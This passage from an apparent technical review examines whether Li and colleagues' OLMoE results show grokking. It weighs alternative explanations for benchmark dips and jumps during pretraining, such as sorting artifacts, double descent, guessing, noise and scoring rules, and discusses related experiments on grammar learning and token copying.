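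The unpublished pairs should look quite different. The four published pairs use the question groups for steps 125,000, 490,000, 615,000 and 855,000. If there were nine groups on each side, the question groups for steps 5,000, 245,000 and 370,000 must have been paired with texts that the model memorised at step 490,000 or later. In those three pairs, the model mastered the questions before it memorised the texts. A tenth question group would leave one group without a partner, but at least two of the pairs would still be in the wrong order for local grokking.

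#### The argument from difficulty

Li and colleagues' best defence is that the lags get longer for texts that the model memorised later, a pattern they describe in the 2025 version as scaling predictably with difficulty. Random matching would tend to produce the opposite pattern, with average lags of four, three, two and one checkpoint intervals for the four groups. The reported lags are one, three, three and four intervals. Only 70 of the 3,024 matchings, or 2.3%, give four positive lags that never shrink from one group to the next, so the similarity scores probably carry some information.

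However, that information may only be a shared order of difficulty. If each later text group is paired with a later question group, the text dates move forward by exactly one checkpoint each time and the question dates by at least one, so the lags, counted in checkpoint intervals, cannot shrink. None of the four lags can be negative either, because the first question group cannot come before the first checkpoint. Of the 126 matchings that keep the order, 70 give positive, non-shrinking lags. The other 56 also give non-shrinking lags, but the first lag is zero.

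So the lengthening lags mean that later-memorised texts resemble later-mastered questions. Ordinary learning would produce this too, if the model takes longer to learn to predict texts about harder mathematics and to answer questions about it. The model wouldn't need to memorise the texts first and then turn what it memorised into a general skill.

### The curve for the whole benchmark

Li and colleagues also plot benchmark performance for each domain without splitting the questions into groups. Goedecke describes this curve as a small early spike, a big drop and then a big jump, while memorisation rises smoothly. The curve avoids the built-in jump only if it includes questions the model never learned to answer.

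The wording of the paper's two versions does not make clear whether the overall curve includes only questions that become consistently correct before pretraining ends. Li and colleagues say in describing their general setup that they "mainly focus" on such questions. The plot's vertical axis reaches 1.0, which would fit that restriction because accuracy on these questions would end close to 100%, but the axis could extend to 1.0 without every curve reaching it. The 2025 version mentions the restriction only for the grouped analysis, which suggests that the overall curve may have included all questions.

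If the overall curve leaves out the failures, this restriction could create a late rise even in a model that learns nothing. Suppose a model makes a new random guess among five options at every checkpoint. About 4% of the questions would qualify by step 980,000, nearly all of them because the last two guesses were right. On those questions, accuracy would stay at about 20% for eight checkpoints and then jump to about 99%. The restriction would not so easily explain the earlier drop, because questions that qualify at different checkpoints must be answered wrongly at different times, and these forced zeros largely average out when the groups are pooled.

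### Controls that would separate the two explanations

The lags are the simplest to check, because nine groups can be matched in only 362,880 ways. A computer could compare every possible matching with the one based on similarity. Publishing the lags for all nine pairs would also show whether the later ones are negative.

Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend using one part of the data to form the groups and another to measure the effect. To test the jump this way, Li and colleagues could fine-tune each checkpoint twice with different random seeds, sort the questions by the results of the first run and plot accuracy from the second. In the made-up example, every group would then follow the straight line from 10% to 100%, with no leaps. If leaps still appeared in the real data, luck in the first fine-tuning run could not explain them. The two runs would still share any temporary quirk of a checkpoint's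 original weights, so a second pretraining run with a different seed would be a stronger check, though it would need far more computing.

As another check, researchers could split the questions in half, date the first half by the existing rule, and give each question in the second half the date of the most similar question in the first. They would then plot accuracy on the second half only. The rule would not force accuracy on these questions to rise at their assigned dates, so a sharp rise there would suggest that the model learned to answer related questions at about the same time.

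Sorting neurons by the time of their peak activity makes almost any recording look like an orderly sequence, so neuroscientists use comparable checks. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* reports repeating the sorting after shifting each neuron's activity by a random amount of time. The order found in ten-second trials then no longer predicted the order in five-second trials. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* reports working out the order from part of a recording and finding the sequences outside that part as well. For OLMoE, the equivalent of the shifted data would be simulated answer histories with the same overall accuracy at each checkpoint and the same spread of difficulty, but only gradual improvement. Any leap in the real groups would have to be larger than the one the rule produces from these simulated histories.

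Finally, Li and colleagues could plot accuracy on all the questions, including those that never qualify. A question with the history 0011111000 currently belongs to no group, even though the model answered it correctly at half of the checkpoints. If many questions have histories like this, losses on questions the model once answered correctly may offset some of the late gains.

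## Why a benchmark score that falls and then rises has several explanations

Goedecke describes an early spike, a drop and a late jump in Li and colleagues' overall benchmark curves. This pattern could reflect grokking, if the model loses some shallow early skill while it memorises and then gains a deeper one. Goedecke is cautious about this reading because ordinary generalisation would also follow memorisation.

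That argument accounts for the late jump but not for the drop before it, and strict grokking doesn't obviously account for the drop either. Goedecke is undecided about Gwern's proposal but hopes that a big AI lab will try it. He expects the training loss in such a run to reach zero fairly quickly while the test loss fails to improve for weeks or months. Even if the test loss then improved, that sequence would give no reason to expect an early spike in the score.

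The smooth climb in memorisation also does not rule out forgetting, because Li and colleagues give each memorised text a single date and plot the cumulative number of texts, which can never fall. If the model had forgotten thousands of texts while the benchmark score fell and relearned them later, the line would still have gone up.

Sorting questions by outcome can create dips of its own, so the explanations below assume that the curve includes every question.

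### A general solution replacing a memorised one

In the small arithmetic networks, held-out accuracy jumped once the memorised answers faded. Accuracy could drop first only if the network learned some general skill early on and memorised answers then overrode it. The best-known runs show no such drop. In Power and colleagues' division run, held-out accuracy started so low that it had little room to fall. Varma and colleagues made accuracy collapse only by moving a trained network to a smaller dataset.

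The closest small-scale case may be semi-grokking. When the training set was near the critical size, Huang and colleagues sometimes saw held-out accuracy level off several times, and they suggest that the network was shifting back and forth between the memorising and the general solution. If the network shifted back far enough, its accuracy could fall before rising again.

This explanation predicts that the network fits its training examples before the rise, and that the rise would happen even without new data. The OLMoE curves don't match the first prediction well, because the number of memorised texts was still climbing when the benchmark scores jumped. They look more like the progression that Huang and colleagues saw in networks too small to memorise all their examples. With the same network size and data, progression appeared under some random seeds and not others, so a single training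 run is weak evidence about it.

### Double descent over training time

A fall followed by a rise is typical of epochwise double descent, which is a different phenomenon from grokking. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) describes it as an error on new examples that first drops, then rises, and finally drops again as training continues. Scores rise when error falls, so this pattern matches the spike, drop and jump that Goedecke describes.

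*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that an image classifier's test accuracy can fall and then rise during training. In one experiment, they gave 20% of the training images a random wrong label and trained networks of different sizes for up to 4,000 passes through the training data. Small networks improved steadily on test images. Medium-sized networks improved and then got worse. In large networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and fell again.

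They explain the peak using a quantity called effective model complexity. For a given network and training procedure, this is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

$$\text{EMC} = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Longer training raises a network's effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of training examples it can fit with almost no error. Test error may rise when the EMC is close to the actual number of training examples. At that point the network can only just fit its data, so there is effectively one solution, and forcing it to fit wrong labels ruins its overall structure. When the network has more capacity than it needs, many solutions fit, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels and still classifies new images well. Without wrong labels, the peak in test error often shrinks to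 a plateau.

Double descent doesn't require a general mechanism to replace a memorising one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent with increasing model size in a linear model as well as in a deep network. Huang and colleagues connect double descent with grokking, but they also compare models of different sizes. On small training sets, increasing network size changed the outcome from partial memorisation to pure memorisation and then to grokking, so final accuracy rose, fell and rose again with size. That comparison provides little evidence about a dip within one training run.

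Double descent is an unlikely explanation for OLMoE as a whole. The model had far too little capacity to memorise its corpus, and it kept training on new text. Its effective model complexity (EMC) should therefore have stayed far below the number of training examples, where Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis predicts steady improvement. A small, heavily repeated part of the corpus could still cause double descent. In that case, training error on that part should approach zero around the time the benchmark score dips, and adding more distinct examples to it should delay the dip.

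### Guessing and answer formats

A model can lose points without losing any knowledge. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and D is the right answer to 32 of them. An early checkpoint that always answers D scores 32%. A later one that spreads its guesses evenly scores about 25%. The score then climbs only when the model learns the subject, so the curve shows a small spike, a drop and a large jump.

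Benchmark accuracy sometimes stays at chance level for long periods of training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Accuracy on MMLU stayed around 25%, which is chance level, until the pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually.

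Accuracy cannot distinguish a model that guesses evenly among the options from one that always gives the same answer, but a score that uses the model's confidence can. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal probabilities (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each of them 25% has a Brier score of $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. A model that always gives D a probability of 100%, and is right a quarter of the time, averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident.

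Li and colleagues refer to a "random-accuracy phase" before the sustained rise in each domain, and they exclude it when they calculate correlations with accuracy. The spike and the drop both fall within that phase. Guessing is a plausible explanation for them in the chemistry and commonsense domains, which use multiple-choice questions, but much less plausible in mathematics and code, where a guess is rarely right. Reordering the multiple-choice options and counting how often each checkpoint picks each letter would test this explanation.

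The answer format can also distort scores, as with OLMoE's slow start at answering by letter. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 language models, warns that models often follow instructions poorly during pretraining, which can make their evaluations misleading. Its developers therefore preferred benchmarks whose scores were stable during pretraining and agreed with results after later training. A score could also drop if a model switched from short answers that the scoring program recognises to longer ones that it does not.

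Format cannot fully explain the drop, though. Du and colleagues point out that RACE, a reading test, uses a format similar to MMLU's, yet their models improved on it from the start. They suggest that MMLU is harder. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning should also have reduced any format problem, although it may not have helped every checkpoint equally. If format caused the drop, the drop should disappear when researchers score the same checkpoints in another way, for example by comparing the probabilities of the full answers instead of the letters.

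### Changes to the training recipe

Developers usually lower the learning rate over a run, and some also change the mixture of training text. Either can affect a benchmark score. While the learning rate is high, each update can push the weights past a good solution, and lowering it lets them settle. Du and colleagues gave each of 28 smaller models its own learning-rate schedule because a model performs best when the learning rate reaches its minimum at the end of training. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run may therefore score lower than a finished model that trained on the same amount of text.

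Changing the training mixture affects scores more selectively. If a model trains on less mathematics for a while, its mathematics score may fall, then recover when the mathematics returns. The lower loss on unseen research papers in Banaei and colleagues' re-run was a milder effect of this kind.

Neither change is a likely cause of OLMoE's early drop. Its developers shuffled the corpus before each pass, so the mixture should have stayed nearly constant during the first pass. A sudden change in the training recipe should also affect several benchmarks and the training loss at the same step. Researchers could confirm the cause by restarting from a checkpoint just before the change and training without it.

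### Sampling error and unstable checkpoints

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that its authors could have asked. If a model would answer a proportion $p$ of all such questions correctly, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 5 percentage points on the 100 questions of MMLU's college chemistry test, 3.9 on the 164 problems of HumanEval+ and 0.5 on the 10,000 items that Li and colleagues report for each domain. Without the 10% of items that Li and colleagues removed, the first two tests would have about 90 and 148 questions, with standard errors of 5.3 and 4.1 points. If the 10,000 items include several copies of each question, the copies don't enlarge the sample of questions.

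Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions is usually more precise than using different questions, because both get the same easy and hard items. If the result changes on $k$ of $n$ questions, and each change is equally likely to go either way, the difference in score has a standard error of $\sqrt{k}/n$. For example, 20 changes on a 100-question test give a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

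Dips are also nearly unavoidable when scores vary at random. Ten different scores can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and all but 512 contain a fall followed by a rise. A small dip on a short test therefore needs no special explanation.

#### Noise that more questions do not remove

The model's own performance also varies from one checkpoint to the next. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, saving checkpoints every few hundred to about a thousand steps. Scores generally rose over the long run, but in every category except machine translation they also fluctuated throughout training, and answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong long after the early stages.

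They measured the fluctuation as the average change between neighbouring checkpoints,

$$\text{MTV} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\big|L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t)\big|,$$

where $L(\theta_t)$ is the score at checkpoint $t$ and $m$ is the number of checkpoints. Larger models were not consistently steadier. Over the last fifth of the 13B model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions, 1.8 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.5 for mathematical reasoning.

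Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that ARC-Challenge scores ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1B models. They also trained 20 such models, varying either the starting weights or the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints tended to have scores that differed more between these runs. On some benchmarks, such as the yes/no questions of BoolQ, scores varied a lot between checkpoints even though the question set was large enough to keep sampling error small.

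Fluctuations like these can reverse the result of an experiment. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial bracket sequences helps a language model. On the grammar test BLiMP, the apparent effect changed sign in five or six of 12 comparisons when the researchers averaged several checkpoints instead of using one. The effect on average scores across other downstream tasks never changed sign.

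OLMoE's scores without fine-tuning include a dip of about this size. In Ying and colleagues' results, its GSM8K score fell from 6.4% to 5.0% and then returned to 6.0%. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The fall is less than two standard errors of the difference, so noise could explain it. Noise could also explain a drop of a few points in Li and colleagues' chemistry or code scores, but not a large drop on CommonsenseQA, which has more than 10,000 questions.

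More checkpoints would help settle this. Li and colleagues used ten, whereas *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) evaluated between 61 and 94 from each of six training runs. OLMoE's developers released many more than ten, so researchers could average each checkpoint's score with those of several neighbours. Nishida and colleagues instead averaged the weights of neighbouring checkpoints, which reduced the fluctuations in most categories. This also raised the 13B model's overall score from 0.477 to 0.483 with one of the longer averaging windows.

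Using only well-behaved benchmarks is also risky. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a Hindi language model, kept the benchmarks whose scores rose steadily with training and varied little between checkpoints. That makes sense for monitoring progress, but it would also tend to exclude any task on which a model really did improve late and suddenly.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Benchmark scoring can make steady learning look sudden, just as exact matching does in extraction tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. Suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is

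$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}.$$

For a ten-token answer, equal steps in $p$ produce larger and larger gains in exact-answer accuracy:

| Accuracy per token | Exact ten-token answers | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but their formula matched the shape of published results. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

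Their argument concerns model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training time. Suppose the loss on a 50-token solution to a problem fell by 0.05 nats per token, which is the tolerance in Li and colleagues' memorisation rule. The solution would become $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as likely. Li and colleagues measured the loss on web pages rather than solutions, but a change too small to count as learning on those pages could still greatly affect the test score.

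Multiple-choice scoring can make a benchmark score fall even while the probability of the right answer rises. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the others 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, so it answers correctly. Later it gives the right option 0.40 but one wrong option 0.45, so it answers incorrectly. Exact-match scoring cannot explain such a drop, because the probability of getting all $L$ tokens right, $p^L$, never falls while the per-token probability $p$ rises.

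Heineman and colleagues compared ordinary scores with a continuous one, the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the spread of scores between different models by the fluctuation between late checkpoints of one model. For small models, switching to the continuous score raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. But the continuous score is less direct, since a model may assign a high probability to a correct solution without being able to produce one.

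#### Replies to the scoring argument

Several studies report jumps in performance that remain when they use continuous metrics. Du and colleagues rescored their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below the threshold. They relate this to grokking and suggest that a model may fit some patterns, such as addition, while still underfitting the corpus as a whole.

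That is good evidence that scoring doesn't create every threshold. It is weaker evidence for grokking, because the loss was still falling and the scores climbed gradually. In their main experiment, Du and colleagues found a correlation of −0.87 between training loss and GSM8K accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between training loss and mathematics accuracy. This may be largely because Du and colleagues covered three whole training runs, while Li and colleagues used only a few later checkpoints, when the loss was changing less and a correlation would be harder to detect.

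The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that scores on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation, still jump under a different metric. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total gain in score by a typical change from one model to the next. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give only 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

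*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes some of the apparent suddenness to chance. In its experiments, small models learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers. The scores of models trained with different random seeds fell into clusters instead of spreading out evenly, even when the score was continuous (the highest loss on any token of the answer). OLMoE's checkpoints come from one run, so a late jump in that run might come early, or not at all, with another seed.

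*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly and together. These changes suggest that a small model can reorganise suddenly during training, but they don't establish that it had memorised its training text first, as grokking in the strict sense requires.

### Which observations separate the explanations

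*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether an apparent jump remains when the metric, prompt or group of questions changes, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. The same checks are useful for a dip. Every explanation in the table can produce a score that falls and then rises, except exact-match scoring of steady improvement, which can produce only the rise. The dip alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause, and neither is a memorisation count that cannot fall. The last column gives the observation that would best distinguish each explanation from the rest.

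| Explanation | Memorisation of training texts | Loss | New questions of the same kind | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solution replaces a memorised one | Nearly complete before the rise | Low on training texts; high on held-out texts until late | Same late rise | The rise still happens with no new training data |
| Double descent | Nears completion around the dip | Near zero on training texts around the dip; held-out loss may peak there | Same dip and rise | More distinct training examples delay the dip |
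| Guessing or constant answers | Unrelated to the dip | Falls smoothly | Early spike changes with the answer key | Reordering the options removes the spike |
| Answer format | Unrelated to the dip | Falls smoothly on the text of the answers | Same dip, but only in that format | Another answer format removes the dip |
| Change of learning rate or data mixture | May change at the same step | Changes at the same step | Same dip, often on several benchmarks | Continuing without the change removes the dip |
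| Sampling error | Unrelated to the dip | Falls smoothly | No consistent dip | A larger set of questions removes the dip |
| Unstable checkpoints | May fluctuate too | May fluctuate slightly | Same dip at that checkpoint | Averaging neighbouring checkpoints removes the dip |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Unrelated to the jump | Falls smoothly on the answers | Same late rise | A continuous score rises gradually |

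## Training runs that separate seen from unseen test items

Researchers who train a language model themselves know exactly which text it has processed, so they can compare its scores on test items that occur in that text with its scores on items that don't. Muckatira and colleagues did this with grammar and found that their models usually mastered items with familiar phrases a few hundred training steps before the others. Their design avoids several problems of the OLMoE study. Both groups of items test the same skill, and the models are not fine-tuned before the test. The training text alone determines an item's group, so the sorting cannot create a jump in the score curves.

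### Grammar items with familiar and unfamiliar phrases

Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. They trained the 60-million-parameter model three times with different random seeds and based their main analysis on it.

The checkpoints were tested on BLiMP, which consists of 67 sets of sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one detail that makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

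For each sentence, they extracted a critical phrase, the shortest run of words that contains the difference and the context needed to judge it. Here the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counts as exposed if either phrase occurs word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The lag is the difference between the first checkpoints at which the two groups reach 80% accuracy:

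$$\Delta t = t_{\text{unexposed}}(80\%) - t_{\text{exposed}}(80\%).$$

| Set of sentence pairs | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Lag in each run (steps) | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 883 / 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, not measurable | 2 of 2 |
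| Irregular past participles | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences such as "There is soon to be a cat" | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

In the run without a measurable lag, the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. The lags are about as long as the models took to learn the exposed pairs. For irregular past participles, for example, the exposed pairs in the run with the median timing reached 80% at step 400 or 500, and the unexposed pairs did so at step 1,000.

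To judge whether a lag was significant, Muckatira and colleagues compared it with the lags from 1,000 random splits of the same pairs into groups of the same sizes. If $c$ of the random splits gave a lag at least as long as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{c+1}{1{,}001}.$$

In eight of the 14 measurable runs on the five sets with lags, no random split matched the real one ($p = 0.001$), so chance and unequal group sizes are poor explanations.

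The smallest and largest models generally showed the same order. On most sets, the smallest model reached 80% on the unexposed pairs before the largest did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that its limited capacity may have forced it to find general patterns sooner, but they trained the largest model at half the learning rate, which could be a simpler explanation.

#### How the selection affects the result

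Muckatira and colleagues chose the sets partly by their results. They excluded 19 sets that the model learned too early and 27 on which it never reached 80%. They applied further filters, which left the six in the table, and then dropped the one without a significant lag. Counting that set, five out of six showed a significant lag. That is still far more than chance would produce, but the result applies only to grammar on which a small model reaches 80%, and not too early in training.

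One filter probably removed longer delays by excluding sets where accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. On one excluded set, which tests verb agreement with irregular plurals, accuracy peaked at 75.3% on the unexposed pairs and 81.8% on all pairs together. Accuracy on the exposed pairs must have been ahead there too, but the run was too short to measure the lag.

### Word frequency as an alternative explanation

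The random splits don't rule out that the exposed pairs were easier. A phrase made of common words is more likely to occur somewhere in 200 million tokens, so the exposed group should contain more common words. Random splits spread common words evenly between the groups, which removes this difference as well as the difference in exposure.

An older experiment suggests that word frequency matters a great deal. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then put back enough sentences for each verb form to occur a fixed number of times. Afterwards they tested subject–verb agreement in grammatical but mostly meaningless sentences. They compared subject–verb pairs that had occurred together in training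 with pairs that had not:

| Occurrences of each verb form | Error on seen pairs (%) | Error on unseen pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 14.5 |

Among verbs of equal frequency, having seen the pair in training made little difference to the error. Going from 10 to 100 occurrences of the verb roughly halved the error for both seen and unseen pairs. These results come from finished models, so they don't show when each pair became easy, but they suggest how a lag could arise. Muckatira and colleagues' models processed about 100,000 tokens per step. A verb that occurs twice per million tokens would reach 100 occurrences at step 500, and one that occurs once per million at step 1,000. If a model needs about 100 examples of a verb to learn whether it is singular or plural, it would learn the rarer verb about 500 steps later,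 whether or not it had seen any particular phrase.

The relative frequency of the two forms also matters. In Wei, Garrette and colleagues' main model, the error rate was 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one, and 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common. A model that favours the more common form can therefore do worse than guessing on some items.

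The exposed and unexposed pairs in Muckatira and colleagues' first determiner–noun set may also have differed in difficulty from the start, because the exposed pairs were apparently far ahead when the model had processed at most 15% of its text. Accuracy over all the pairs averaged about 57% in the first 300 steps, but accuracy on the unexposed pairs appears to have been only 17% at step 200. The 17% comes from a list of accuracies for one run, which appear to be for the unexposed pairs because they pass 70%, 75% and 80% at the checkpoints reported for those pairs.

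Muckatira and colleagues cite evidence that word frequency has only a small effect on grammar scores in fully trained models. That fits their own finding that the gap narrows with training, but it doesn't rule out a large effect in the first few hundred steps. Matching the exposed and unexposed pairs for the frequency of both word forms would test this directly. Deleting a random half of the phrases from the training text and retraining would be a stronger test, because exposure would no longer depend on how common the words are.

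#### When the phrase appeared

The labels also don't record when the model saw a phrase. A pair counts as exposed from the beginning even if its phrase first occurs at step 1,900. When the exposed group reaches 80% at step 500, the model has seen only a quarter of the text used to define that group.

This mislabelling would tend to shorten a lag caused by seeing the phrases, so it doesn't account for the lag, but it does make the link to exposure harder to establish. The labels also count a pair as exposed if only its ungrammatical phrase occurs. For example, "student perform" is the ungrammatical phrase in one test pair, but it also occurs in correct English, as in "help a student perform". Plotting each pair's score before and after the training step where its grammatical phrase first appeared would show whether seeing that phrase made a difference.

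#### What counts as unseen

Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge that an unexposed pair may test a rule that appears many times in other sentences the model has processed. For example, a model that has never processed "this sketch" has still processed thousands of phrases such as "this house".

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, measured how much models rely on training sentences that are not direct examples of the construction being tested. They trained five models with about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and estimated how strongly each training sentence supported the models' preferences on 15 kinds of BLiMP item. They then set aside direct examples of each construction, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, and trained again. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.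 The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3.2 to 44.4.

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) gave small models indirect evidence about invented words and found that they often failed to generalise from it as people would. But in tests of ordinary English grammar, a model that has not seen a particular pair has still encountered the rule that the pair tests.

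### A lag without a leap

Two smooth curves can produce a lag as long as those in the table. Suppose that accuracy on the exposed pairs follows

$$A(t) = 50 + \frac{45}{1 + e^{-(t-500)/200}}$$

in per cent, and that the unexposed pairs follow the same curve 400 steps later. The two curves pass 80% at about steps 639 and 1,039. With checkpoints every 100 steps, the measured lag is 400 steps, although neither curve ever rises by more than about 5.6 points between checkpoints.

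Some of the measured curves rose abruptly and others did not. In one run, the unexposed pairs in the first subject–verb set passed 70%, 75% and 80% at the same checkpoint, then took another 700 steps to reach 90%. Unexposed sentences with "there" took 600 steps to rise from 70% to 80%, from step 800 to step 1,400. When scores rise that slowly, a small difference in difficulty produces a long lag. The rise from 75% to 80% took 300 steps, so a group scoring 5 points higher throughout would have reached 80% about 300 steps earlier.

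Muckatira and colleagues also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the rise. They measured the log-likelihood margin,

$$m = \log P(\text{grammatical}) - \log P(\text{ungrammatical}),$$

which is positive when the model prefers the grammatical sentence. In the first determiner–noun set, the average margin went from −2.34 at step 200 to −0.82 at step 400, +0.57 at step 600 and +3.12 at step 2,000. The improvement is therefore real on a continuous scale, but it is also fairly gradual.

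The training loss fell throughout, from 7.59 nats per token at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at the end. At a loss of 4.00, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of under 2%, so the models were far from fitting their training text. The models also received new text at every step. The experiment therefore doesn't meet the strict definition of grokking, and Muckatira and colleagues claim only a "pre-training analogue". They contrast their lag between checkpoints with the prolonged gap in networks that train on the same examples many times.

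#### How compressible the phrases became

Their other evidence for a transition is the code length of the unexposed grammatical phrases. As with Morris and colleagues' measure, the more predictable a phrase is to the model, the fewer bits it takes to encode. For most of the sets, code length fell substantially before accuracy on the unexposed pairs reached 80% and changed little afterwards. Muckatira and colleagues interpret this, together with the rise in accuracy, as a sign that the model was learning the underlying pattern while code length was falling.

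The timing is weak evidence for this, because the model was getting better at predicting nearly everything during the same period, which starts at step 100 and ends between steps 600 and 1,100, depending on the set. About three-quarters of the total drop in overall training loss had already happened by step 600. Much of the code length of "this sketch" also comes from predicting an uncommon noun, which has little to do with grammar. It would help to compare the code length of the ungrammatical phrases. If both code lengths shrank at the same rate, the change would reflect vocabulary, while a widening difference between them would reflect grammar.

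### Copying from earlier in a text

Researchers can also create unseen test items from random tokens. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, used such items to test how well a model can repeat something from earlier in its input. They trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test input contained 50 random sequences, averaging 18 tokens each, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, which the model had to complete. Because the tokens were random, the model could succeed only by copying.

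Averaged over three random seeds, training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion tokens and surged at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues point to further similarities with grokking. Models trained with different batch sizes learned to copy after about the same number of steps, roughly 38,000, despite having processed very different amounts of text. With dropout, the surge came earlier, at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion.

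Lv and colleagues put "Grok" in quotation marks in their title, and they argue only that their result resembles grokking. They acknowledge that the training loss measures the prediction of ordinary text, whereas their test measures copying, so a stable loss doesn't show that the model had mastered copying on its training data. They therefore also tracked a score for how much the model benefits from earlier context in ordinary text. It stabilised after about 4,000 steps, or 1.85 billion tokens, long before test accuracy stopped improving.

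That is better evidence of a delay than the loss alone, but the test may be harder than copying in ordinary text. Its input is about 900 tokens long, close to the model's limit of 1,024, and contains 50 sequences that the model could confuse. In ordinary text, a model can also use word meanings to copy. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models have separate mechanisms for copying whole words and individual tokens, and that they need the token mechanism to copy nonsense. A model could therefore become good at copying in ordinary text well before it can copy random tokens.

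#### Later work on the timing

The token-copying mechanism relies on induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they could predict when these heads begin to form from two training settings:

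$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $U$ is the number of training steps, $B$ the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in each sequence. The formula worked for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

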